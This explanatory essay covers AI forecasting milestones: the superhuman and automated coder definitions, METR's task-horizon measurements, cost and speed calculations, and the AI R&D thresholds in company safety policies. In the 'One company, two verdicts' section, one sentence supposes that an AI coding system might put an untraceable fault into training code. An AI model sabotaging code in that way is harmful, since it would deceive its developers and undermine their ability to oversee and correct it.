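# Defining a superhuman coder, and the task length that would mark one

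## Measuring coding AI by the length of the tasks it can finish

A superhuman coder is a hypothetical AI system that can do all the programming in AI research as well as the best human engineers, but faster and more cheaply. The term comes from AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that a group of forecasters published in April 2025. They treat such a system as a milestone on the way to AI that does AI research by itself. To predict when it will arrive, they need something they can measure today. The usual measure is the task horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human.

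### Why forecasters single out coding

Programming is only part of what researchers at an AI company do. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divide the work into experiment selection (having ideas, ranking them and interpreting results) and experiment implementation (writing, running and monitoring the code). They expect AI to take over implementation first. Coding data is plentiful, and a computer can quickly check whether a program passes its tests, but there is no equally quick way to check whether an experiment was worth running.

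Coding is also one part of a loop that the whole company repeats. A team codes up an idea, tries it at a tiny scale, fixes the bugs, tries it at a larger scale, and perhaps puts it into the next big training run. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that superhuman coders would make the code-writing part of this loop about 100 times faster. They estimate that the whole loop would be only about five times faster, because experiments would still take computer time and people would still have to argue about what the results mean. At that speed, one week of work on better algorithms would achieve what five weeks would have achieved without AI help. The estimate rests largely on intuition, as they later stressed in a disclaimer. Still, even doubling the speed would matter a lot, because it would speed up the building of the next AI systems, which may in turn be better at coding.

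Some of this seems to be happening already. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, studied internal evidence from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

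### The tasks

METR also produced the horizon measurements. An ordinary benchmark gives the percentage of a fixed set of problems that a model solves. Weak models score near zero, strong ones soon score near 100%, and the percentage means little to anyone who hasn't looked at the problems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed human working time as a common scale instead. One reason to expect it to work is that AI agents, models that act through software tools over many steps, often seemed able to do each step but not to string the steps together.

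Their suite held 170 tasks, nearly all of them from three sets.

| Set | Tasks | Human time per task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the one of four files most likely to have a password in it |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from example files (56 minutes) |
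| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Cut the running time of a script that trains a language model further, without changing what the script does |

Most of the tasks in the suite come from HCAST, which covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The oldest models, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, fail every task that takes a person more than a minute, so METR wrote the very short SWAA questions to give them a measurable horizon. The RE-Bench tasks are the closest to the daily work of engineers at an AI company. A program scores every task, so the tasks are tidier and more self-contained than most real work.

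### From human timings to a horizon

METR pays people, whom it calls baseliners, to attempt tasks so that it can measure how long the tasks take humans. The baseliners for HCAST and RE-Bench were professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. On HCAST, they worked in the same software environment as the AI agents, with their screens recorded, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other baseliners' times. The length of an HCAST task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average that a single very slow attempt does not dominate. METR had no usable baseline for 21 HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated their lengths.

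The other two sets were timed differently. METR's own staff answered the SWAA questions in a web app that could time an answer of a second or two. On RE-Bench, the baseliners had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, so those tasks are eight hours long by definition. The pass mark was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. In total, people made more than 800 attempts across the three sets, which took 2,529 hours. The method has weaknesses that matter more as tasks get longer, including that failed attempts are left out of the average time.

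Next, each AI system attempts the same tasks, about eight times per task. A simple program around the model lets it write and run code. Every attempt counts as either a success or a failure, so an agent that gets partway through a RE-Bench problem but stays below the human pass mark has failed.

Then Kwa and colleagues fit a curve for each model, a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of human time:

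$$p_{\text{success}}(\text{model},\text{task})=\sigma\big((\log h_{\text{model}}-\log t_{\text{task}})\cdot\beta_{\text{model}}\big)$$

Here $t_{\text{task}}$ is the time a human takes to do the task, and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The other two quantities come from fitting the curve to the model's record of successes and failures. $h_{\text{model}}$ is the 50% horizon, because when a task is that long, the two logarithms cancel and $\sigma(0)$ is one half. $\beta_{\text{model}}$ is the slope, which determines how fast the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

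The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. Rearranging the formula gives the odds of success as $(h/t)^{\beta}$. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is $h/4^{1/\beta}$. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the March 2025 paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Those figures imply a slope close to 1, which means that doubling the task length roughly halves the odds of success. On the fitted curve, the model would complete about one in three tasks that take a person two hours, and about one in five that take four.

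This method works only if human time predicts how hard a task is for AI. On this suite it did so fairly well, with the logarithm of human time explaining about 83% of the variation in average success between tasks. The fit has a visible kink around one minute, where SWAA ends and HCAST begins. In a later reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption of a straight-line relation between AI difficulty and the logarithm of human time, and fitted a flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks at the two ends of that range are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. Elsewhere the relation is close to the straight line METR assumed. This mildly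 supports extrapolating to longer tasks, but the longest tasks in the 2025 suite took about 30 hours, and a reanalysis cannot show what happens at lengths where there are no tasks.

An AI with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds in about half its attempts at two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon METR then put at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

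### The result of March 2025

Kwa and colleagues ran the method on 13 leading models released between 2019 and early 2025 and plotted each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date. The points fell close to a straight line. The 50% horizon had doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizon was much shorter for every model but had doubled every 213 days.

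GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, according to the paper's later revision, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 59 minutes is almost eleven doublings longer, reached in six years. At an 80% success rate, the same model's horizon is about 15 minutes, which Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used in *Timelines Forecast* as the starting point of their extrapolation for AI 2027.

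Task length explained why models at the time could beat experts on exam questions, which are short tasks, yet could not carry out a substantial project on their own. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the plain-language post released with the paper, reported that these models succeeded almost always on tasks that take people under 4 minutes, but less than a tenth of the time on tasks that take more than about 4 hours.

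The growth rate is more certain than any single model's horizon. If the suite's tasks are unusually easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too high, but the slope of the trend hardly changes. A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error matters little for judging whether AI progress is speeding up, but it matters for a milestone defined as a particular horizon, because a model could appear to reach it too early or too late.

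The slope also depends on the years included. Kwa and colleagues saw signs of faster growth from 2024 on. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon barely changed, at 60 minutes, but the doubling time for models since 2023 was 131 days. The seven-month doubling time therefore describes 2019 to early 2025 and is a poor guide to the pace since. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November 2026 and adds much longer tasks, as reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

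### What the horizon is not

The writer Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, complaining that people are "reading too much into the graph". In a two-hour horizon, the two hours are how long the task takes a human, which is a measure of its difficulty. The most common mistake is to think they are how long the AI can work on its own. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, according to METR, partly because they often write in one go what a person would write in several drafts, and partly because they have less to look up. A system with a two-hour horizon may well finish a two-hour task in half an hour.

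The mistake can also be made in the other direction. Suppose an agent runs unattended overnight and solves a thousand separate maths problems, each of which would take a person an hour. METR would count that as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could have divided up the problems. A long task, in the sense used here, cannot be split up this way. METR's example is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

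Long horizons are measured in working time rather than calendar time. A work week is 40 hours, a work month is about 167 hours (the figure Kwa and colleagues use), and a work year is 2,000 hours. A calendar month, by comparison, has more than 700 hours. An AI with a one-month horizon can do tasks that would take a skilled person a month of ordinary working days, however quickly the AI finishes them.

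METR's trend yields a date only once a forecaster picks the horizon that AI must reach. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to the AI 2027 forecast, starts by extending the trend and then, by its own description, guesses which horizon would correspond to the full automation of coding. That guess has much less data behind it than the trend does, and estimates can differ widely. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland's central estimate of the horizon required was ten years, while Jurkovic's was a month and a half for the same milestone. The choice is difficult partly because forecasters must settle what counts as a superhuman coder, since an AI that could replace a company's programmers is less capable than one that must also outnumber and outpace them thirtyfold. They must also decide what horizon, at what success rate and on which tasks, would show that such a coder had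 arrived.

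## Defining the milestone: whose work must be replaced

Forecasters who agree on everything an AI system does inside a company can still disagree about whether it has automated coding, because they define the milestone differently. They may differ on whether coding includes working out what a vague request means or only writing programs, whether to compare the AI with the company's average engineer or its best, how much computing power the AI may use, and whether people can step in when it gets stuck. A task-length threshold means little until someone has made all four choices.

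### The superhuman coder, clause by clause

In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic defined the superhuman coder (SC) by how many AI agents a company could run and how fast they would work. With 5% of its total computing power, the company could run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers. On average, each agent would finish the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

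The 5% limit rules out a system that can match the engineers only by using computing power the company needs for experiments and for training its next model. It also makes the milestone depend on the company's hardware as well as on the AI. The same system could fall short at one company and qualify at another with the same number of engineers but ten times as many chips.

Speed here means the time taken to finish a task, so an agent gets no credit for producing text hundreds of times faster than a person if it needs many attempts to get a program right. "On average" means that the agents can be slower on some tasks if they are fast enough on others to compensate.

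A superhuman coder is measured against the company's best engineer, who is presumably much better than the professionals METR paid to time its tasks. When the AI Futures Project restated the definition in December 2025, it described a company whose coders all become as competent as the best one, even before they are made 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous.

The agents must also be able to do the tasks in every human researcher's area of expertise, which no single engineer can. Someone who writes fast low-level code for AI chips may know little about preparing training data. A system that excelled at one and failed at the other would not be an SC.

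"Coding tasks" covers more than writing a program to a specification. In the same forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic list what an AI might still lack after matching the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of eight-hour research engineering problems. It would have to change more than 20,000 lines of code in projects of more than 500,000 lines, work from a vague description of the goal without ready-made tests, and handle several interdependent projects, such as a training pipeline and the pipeline that analyses its data. It would also have to do all this on the exact projects that AI companies pursue.

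The definition doesn't require an SC to come up with ideas for experiments, decide which to run first, or have research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Lifland and Jurkovic expect the first SC to have at least the taste of a median researcher at a leading company, but an AI with much worse taste could qualify. So people at a company with an SC might still choose every experiment.

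Coding and taste are hard to separate in practice. When a training run gives a strange result, finding out whether a bug caused it is coding, and deciding whether it deserves a follow-up is taste. One engineer may do both within an hour. The more of these small judgements a forecaster counts as coding, the more capable an SC has to be.

### The automated coder

The automated coder (AC), which the AI Futures Project has used as its main coding milestone since December 2025, drops the 30-fold requirements. An AC can replace a company's entire coding staff. For its forecasting model, the AI Futures Project turned this into a test. A present-day AI company replaces all its human coders with the system, which can use 5% of the company's compute. The system qualifies as an AC if work goes as fast as it would with the human coders and no AI.

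An AC must do the same tasks as an SC, but the standard is much lower, because it only has to match the output of the existing staff, including the weak engineers. No individual agent has to be as fast as the best engineer, since many slower agents could together produce the same output. The test is set in the present day, with present-day hardware, so a company cannot reach AC sooner just by buying more chips.

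A separate milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, covers choosing experiments. It must qualify as an AC and also match the research taste of the company's top researcher. It gets only 1% of the compute for the taste part, because people at AI companies currently put more labour into coding than into thinking up and selecting experiments.

In 2026 the AI Futures Project began to describe AC in terms of an employer's choice. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a company has reached AC when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August the project kept this test and added a hiring variant, in which AC arrives when AIs alone can do the full range of coding tasks, so that a company would rather hire only AIs than only humans. The same update calls SC "similar but somewhat stronger".

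Every wording compares a company with only AI coders to a company with only human ones. Real companies use both, and people could still be very useful to a company that has just reached AC. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, has a median guess that AI will by then make engineers about 20 times as fast as they would be without it. That is possible if the AI does most tasks very quickly but is slow or clumsy at a few. Working alone, it would spend most of its time on those few and do no better overall than the human staff, but it would be far more productive if engineers took them over.

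### One company, two verdicts

A system can pass the model's test and fail the layoff test, or the reverse. At a hypothetical company with 300 engineers and 100 research scientists, the engineers finish 100 units of coding work a month without AI.

The company builds a system that can finish 80 units a month by itself on 5% of the company's compute. This is less than the 100 the model's test requires, so the system fails. But the layoff test has no 5% limit. The system finishes 130 units on 10% of the compute, and the engineers' salaries would pay for the extra chips. The research scientists, who would keep their jobs, can write some code when the system gets stuck. The managers would rather lose the engineers than the AI, so the system passes the layoff test.

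If the company instead had a system that finished 110 units on 5% of the compute, it would pass the model's test. But the managers might worry that the system could put a fault into the training code that nobody left at the company could trace, and that they could not easily rehire the engineers. If they had to choose, they would then give up the AI and keep the engineers. The system would fail the layoff test because of a risk that the speed of the work doesn't reflect.

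The two human baselines can also diverge. The model's test uses present-day engineers. After several years of working with AI, the same engineers might face millions of lines of AI-written code and finish only 60 units a month without help. A system that finishes 70 units alone would then beat them, though still well short of the original 100.

If AI keeps improving quickly, these differences may not matter much to a forecast, because a system that passes both tests would arrive soon after one that passes either. They matter more if progress slows near the threshold, or if people want to decide whether AC has already arrived.

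### A choice that no company faces

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected to the layoff test, calling it "a purely hypothetical decision that no company actually faces". Two forecasters who disagreed about whether AC had arrived could not settle it by imagining the result of each choice, because a company that gave up either its engineers or its AI would presumably fall behind its competitors and go out of business. A company could do without its engineers only well after the milestone had been reached.

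The reader also described a range of situations, from one where losing the engineers would be a catastrophe for the company, through one where it would be a serious but manageable setback, to one where the company has already let them go because their work was no longer worth the pay. The reader argued that unless companies move through this whole range quickly, it is unclear which point the milestone marks.

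In reply, one of the forecasters conceded the weaknesses and asked for a better idea. The team had considered various alternatives, "which all seemed worse".

Kokotajlo's own numbers support the first half of the objection. If engineers and AI together are 20 times as fast as engineers alone, and AI alone only just matches the engineers, then a company at the threshold would lose 95% of its coding speed by giving up either one, so no company would run that experiment. The same numbers partly answer the second half. The reader's range measures only how much the company would lose without its engineers, while the layoff test compares that loss with the loss from giving up the AI. On Kokotajlo's numbers, the two losses become equal while both are still catastrophic, so AC comes at the start of the range, long before layoffs make business sense. The milestone therefore marks a definite point,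 but outsiders could not see a company pass it, and the company itself might not notice.

Another reader raised a harder case in a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. AI might make development 10 or 100 times faster while one unsolved weakness still kept the company from laying off its engineers. If that weakness would halt the work without people, coding clearly isn't automated under the layoff test. Yet a company coding 100 times faster would already have most of what makes the milestone important. A forecaster who cares about the speed of AI progress might see that speed arrive before AC does.

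A third reader of the AI Futures Project's blog suggested instead that the milestone be the point at which a company's spending on AI reaches a certain fraction of its payroll. The reader argued that labour law distorts layoff decisions, whereas a company that spends nearly as much on AI as on engineers' salaries evidently values the two about equally.

This proposal's advantage is that an accountant could check it, but spending depends on price as well as usefulness. If an AI could replace every engineer for a tenth of their salaries, the company's AI bill would never come near its payroll. Conversely, a company might spend as much on AI as on engineers because AI makes those engineers so productive, and still be unable to do the work without them. An AI company also runs its own models at cost, so its bill would look smaller than an outside customer's for the same work. The ratio is useful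 evidence that a company relies on AI, but weak evidence that the AI could work alone.

### METR's 99% milestone

A hundredfold speed-up with people still employed is close to the milestone in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a METR research note by Thomas Kwa from February 2026. The note covers the automation of all AI research and development (R&D), not just coding. Kwa does not treat research taste as a separate skill. He regards its early stages as continuous with the planning that coding involves, and ignores its later stages.

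In the model, AI automates a fraction $f$ of the tasks, and people work only on the rest. AI does its own share so fast that it never holds anything up, and no amount of extra work on automated tasks can make up for a missing human one. The speed-up is then

$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{1}{1-f}$$

If AI automates half the tasks, the staff can put twice as much labour into each remaining task, and the work goes twice as fast. At 99%, the whole staff works on the last 1%, and the work goes 100 times as fast. For January 2026, Kwa assumed that the share of tasks automated, $f$, was between 25% and 50%, which means a speed-up of 1.33 to 2 times.

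Kwa chose a curve on which automation approaches 100% but never reaches it. The AI Futures Project's curve for coding levels off at 105% by default, so AI does all the coding once it is capable enough. Kwa finds the 105% somewhat arbitrary. But the AI Futures Project points out that if the curve leveled off at 100%, people would always be better than AI at some important coding tasks, which its forecasters consider unrealistic.

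Whether a company at 99% also has an AC depends on what is in the last 1%. If it consists of judgements about which experiments to run, AI does all the coding and the company could lay off its engineers. If it includes one indispensable piece of coding, the work stops without them, and the company fails both the model's test and the layoff test even though it moves 100 times as fast as it once did. METR's milestone is therefore wider than AC, because it includes research, and more lenient, because it allows some of the work to still need people.

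### The thresholds in company safety policies

AI companies have also written their own thresholds, but for a different purpose. These mark when a company is supposed to strengthen its security and other safeguards. The table gives the thresholds from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since July 2026, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026.

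| Threshold | What must be true | Limit on cost | Compared with AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | Its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers | Competitive, meaning within a factor of 5 | Stronger in scope |
| Anthropic, acceleration | It observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation | None | Could come before or after |
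| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | A model can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI capabilities | Roughly comparable to the human cost, all expenses included | Stronger in scope |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | People have used a model to accelerate AI development, and progress is substantially faster than in the past | None | Could come before or after, probably before |

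Both replacement thresholds include researchers, so a system that codes perfectly but cannot choose a worthwhile experiment would not meet them. In this respect they are closer to the superhuman AI researcher than to AC, though they require an adequate replacement for the staff, not taste equal to the best person's. Anthropic's threshold allows a higher cost than Google DeepMind's. Both cost limits are hard to compare with the 5% of compute that an AC may use, which could be worth more or less than the salaries it replaces.

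Like the layoff test, these thresholds depend on what a model *could* do if the staff were gone. Anthropic has already had difficulty with this kind of judgement. From March 2025, its policy had two thresholds for AI research, one for fully automating entry-level research work and one for dramatically accelerating progress. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold it called AI R&D-4, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

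The acceleration thresholds avoid the hypothetical because they are based on results. In Anthropic's policy, doubling the rate of progress means making as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise make in two. An earlier wording could also have meant doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic ruled out that reading in April 2026. The difference is large because doubling labour does not normally double progress.

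Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. Doubling that rate would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. If compute still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which would take three years at the old rate. AI that speeds up only the research would therefore have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the overall rate.

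Even 99% automation might not triple research output. In METR's model, output is proportional to labour raised to a power $\alpha$, which Kwa's ranges put between about 0.1 and 0.35. If compute stays the same, a hundredfold increase in effective labour then multiplies output by $100^{\alpha}$, or about 1.6 to 5. The lower part of that range is less than a tripling. The fivefold speed-up that Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed for superhuman coders in 2025 would easily meet Anthropic's threshold.

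AC and the acceleration thresholds can therefore come in either order. A company might double its rate of progress with AI that still needs human engineers. Another might build an AC but lack the compute to run many more experiments.

Anthropic's acceleration threshold can also take effect before the doubling happens, because the company only has to expect it. Google DeepMind's covers only acceleration that has already happened, and doesn't quantify "substantially". Google DeepMind considers full automation the more serious of its two levels and recommends stricter security for it. It expects acceleration to come from models built into a company's workflows, so someone who stole only the model would get less of the benefit.

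OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. Critical also calls for safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, but the company still applied it to its Astra model that September, in *Path to Astra*. Elsewhere, OpenAI says it is preparing for fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive successive generations of development. That goes well beyond AC, since the systems would have to decide what to build as well as build it.

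### Why writing most of the code is not enough

An AI that writes 90% of a company's code does not necessarily meet any of these definitions. An engineer might spend 12 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and 28 deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and debugging. If AI takes over 90% of the writing and nothing else, it saves 10.8 hours. The same work then takes 29.2 hours, so the engineer is about 1.4 times as fast. In METR's terms, AI has automated 27% of the job, far short of 99%.

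Real coding agents also do some of the testing and bug-finding, so the true gain may be larger. The share of code written by AI would not reflect this, because it can stay at 90% while AI takes on more of the other 28 hours. AC and the replacement thresholds depend on those hours, because the company must keep its engineers as long as any of that work requires them, however little code they write.

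The acceleration thresholds of Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not mention code. A company could meet them with AI writing half its code. It could also miss them with AI writing all of it, if it lacked the compute to run the experiments that the extra programs were for.

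## Setting the speed and cost requirement

An AI could do every coding task as well as a company's best engineer and still change little if it were slow or expensive enough. For example, a company might have 100 research engineers, $10 billion a year to spend on computing power, and a best engineer who costs $500,000 a year. If it built an AI that matched this engineer in skill and speed but cost 100 times as much, it could run ten copies with 5% of its compute budget, or $500 million. Ten more excellent engineers would help, but they would hardly transform a staff of 100. Even if the AI cost only ten times as much as the engineer, the same money would run only 100 copies, which would roughly double the staff.

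Spending more may not make up for a slow AI. If the AI takes three months to do a job that the engineer finishes in one, running extra copies helps only when someone can divide the job, and many long coding tasks are hard to divide.

In the April 2025 forecast by Lifland and Jurkovic, Jurkovic expected cost to be a real obstacle, with a best guess that the first systems skilled enough to be superhuman coders would have to become 10 to 100 times cheaper before they cost less per hour than an engineer. But Jurkovic also thought it plausible that developers would never let running costs get that high, in which case the first such systems might be cheap from the start.

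### Three thousand fast copies

The 30-fold requirements in the SC definition exclude AI that is too slow or too expensive. For the company with 100 engineers, they call for 3,000 copies running at once on 5% of the compute. A task that takes the best engineer a working month of 160 hours would take a copy 5 hours and 20 minutes. If the copies run day and night, the $500 million comes to about $19 per copy per hour. In that hour, a copy does 30 hours of the best engineer's work, so each of those hours of work costs about 63 cents, compared with $250 when the engineer does it.

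The 5% is roughly the share of compute that Lifland and Jurkovic projected AI companies would be spending on automating research by the time they reached SC. They give less of a reason for the two figures of 30, which quantify "substantially more" agents than engineers and much faster work.

To estimate how long it would take to meet both requirements, the forecasters needed to combine them into one number. They assumed that doubling an engineer's speed is worth as much as quadrupling the number of engineers. Four people have to divide the work, explain it to each other and wait for each other's results, while one person who works twice as fast has none of these problems. On this assumption, a 30-fold gain in speed is worth a 900-fold gain in headcount, and the company also gets 30 times as many workers:

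$$\text{gain in parallel labour}=\text{copies}\times\text{speed}^2=30\times30^2=27{,}000$$

For the company with 100 engineers, this equals 2.7 million engineers working at normal speed. Nobody could organise such a workforce, and the forecasters did not expect research to go 27,000 times faster. The number helps measure how far AI has to improve, because it puts many slow copies and a few fast ones on the same scale.

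### From a human-cost coder to an SC

In the more detailed of the two models in the 2025 forecast, each milestone before the cost-and-speed step describes an AI that works at the same cost and speed as a human. The first three estimates below are for the step from human cost and speed to the 30-fold requirements, in months of AI progress at the 2024 rate. If AI were already speeding up research by then, the step would take less calendar time.

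| Estimate | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 6.9 months | 1 to 48 months |
| Jurkovic | 6 months | 1 to 36 months |
| FutureSearch, two professional forecasters | 13.5 months | 4.5 to 36 months |
| Simpler model, which extends METR's trend | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |

The simpler model has a shorter delay because the AI systems in METR's tests were already cheaper and faster than people. From METR's charts and data, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that an AI run cost about a thirtieth as much as a person's work on the median task. On average, AI was perhaps 5 to 10 times cheaper and roughly 5 times faster. They therefore cut Lifland's figure of 6.9 months by nearly half.

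The intervals are more informative than the medians. Lifland began with a range of 0.35 to 1.5 years, based on price data, and widened it twice to allow for other uncertainties, ending at 0.1 to 4 years. The model then took the geometric mean of 1 month and 48 months, which is 6.9 months, though nobody knows the delay to a tenth of a month.

### Price trends and a correction

Two kinds of price data went into Lifland's range. The first came from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the price per token of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark. A token, the unit AI companies charge by, is a chunk of text about the length of a short word. Epoch found that this price was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50. For trends starting in January 2024 or later, the median was 200.

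Most of Epoch's benchmarks are sets of questions, though, and an SC would have to carry out long projects. The second kind of data came from METR's RE-Bench problems, where the cost of reaching the same score fell roughly tenfold between two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released about four months apart. At that rate, the cost would fall a thousandfold in a year, but Lifland discounted this figure because later data suggested that the improvement between those two versions was unusually large.

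Jurkovic compared the prices of particular models and estimated a slower decline, about tenfold a year. For example, GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens, and about a year and a half later GPT-4o mini had similar benchmark scores for 15 cents. That pair alone suggests a faster decline than tenfold a year. Comparing DeepSeek R1 with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave roughly tenfold, after Jurkovic allowed for R1 using about twice as many tokens.

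In December 2025, the forecasters added a note saying that Lifland had made a mistake. He had asked when AI would become 30 times cheaper and 30 times faster, but a superhuman coder also requires 30 times as many copies. An agent that does a task in a thirtieth of the time for a thirtieth of the cost still costs the same per hour, so the same budget runs the same number of agents, each working 30 times faster. To run 30 times as many agents at that speed, the company needs the cost of a task to fall 900-fold.

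FutureSearch had considered this possibility in April. Its forecasters calculated that a 900-fold fall would take about three years at tenfold a year, but they thought that estimate too conservative. In the most optimistic case, a 30-fold fall at Epoch's median rate would take about ten and a half months. Their median estimate was 13.5 months, much closer to the optimistic case.

The corrected calculation measures progress towards the 27,000. In the RE-Bench data, the newer model needed about a tenth as many tokens, which made it ten times faster without making it cheaper to run for an hour. With speed squared, this is a 100-fold gain every four months, or a millionfold gain a year:

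$$\frac{\log 27{,}000}{\log 1{,}000{,}000}\approx0.74\text{ years}$$

In the Epoch data, most of the improvement comes from cheaper tokens. The calculation assumes that the price per token falls 30-fold and models produce tokens twice as fast after nine months. Each copy then uses twice as many tokens an hour, so the company can afford only 15 times as many copies. The gain is $15\times2^2=60$ in nine months, and at that rate a 27,000-fold gain takes 1.87 years.

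Both answers are longer than Lifland's original median of 6.9 months, though well inside his interval. He had expected the move from expensive to cheap superhuman coders to look more like the RE-Bench data, with models becoming more capable and wasting fewer tokens. That expectation favours the shorter delay, but the RE-Bench figure reflects an unusually large improvement, which is a reason to lean towards the longer one.

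The assumption that speed counts double matters less than one might expect. If doubling speed were worth only a doubling of headcount, the target would fall from 27,000 to 900, but gains in speed would also count for less toward reaching it. The delay would be about one year on the RE-Bench data and a year and a half on Epoch's.

A system can also reach the 27,000 without meeting the definition. If all the progress came from using fewer tokens, as in the RE-Bench calculation, the company would end up with one agent per engineer, each about 164 times as fast. That scores 27,000 on the forecasters' scale but falls far short of 30 agents per engineer. Most companies would presumably be just as happy with this system as with one that met the definition.

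### What the automated coder leaves out

Without the 30-fold requirements, a forecast of AC can leave out this delay. The 5% limit on compute still applies, but it is much looser when the AI only has to match the existing staff. At the company with 100 engineers, the limit is $500 million a year, or $5 million for each engineer replaced, which is ten times what the best one costs. An AC could therefore arrive before the human-cost coder, where the table's estimates begin.

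The price of AI then matters mainly after a company reaches AC. A company that has only just done so can replace its staff's output but may have little computing power left for more agents. As running costs fall, the same budget pays for more and faster copies, and the company can move towards SC even if the AI's skill stays the same. The corrected estimates suggest that the move from AC to SC would take about nine months to two years at the 2024 rate of progress if the AC starts at human cost and speed, and longer if it starts out more expensive than the company's engineers.

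### What AI labour cost in 2026

By September 2026, the hourly price of a leading AI agent was already low enough for an SC at this hypothetical company. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a Latent.Space newsletter article based on early access from OpenAI, put the price of running one agent at just under $6 an hour. The model produced 33 tokens a second, at no more than $50 per million tokens. At that hourly price, running 3,000 agents day and night would cost less than $160 million a year, about a third of the $500 million available.

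The speed requirement is further from being met. METR reports that successful agents work several times faster than contractors who are new to the project, but an SC has to outpace the best engineer, who already knows the code. A company can gain some speed by having an agent split its work among many subagents, but Latent.Space warns that this costs much more than $6 an hour.

The hourly price also leaves out how much an agent gets done. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure that includes this, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an AI agent and human engineers would improve a program by the same amount. In METR's experience, agents do better on small budgets and people on large ones.

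METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. Two of the most active told METR, in effect, that each further 1% reduction took about 16 hours of work, which costs $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR rounded this to $2,500 and stressed that the estimate was very uncertain.

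The agents started from a record set in March 2026, and METR spent more than $10,000 on them. Their expenditure horizons were between zero and about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimated that human labour would have produced the same improvements for $2,500 to $3,750.

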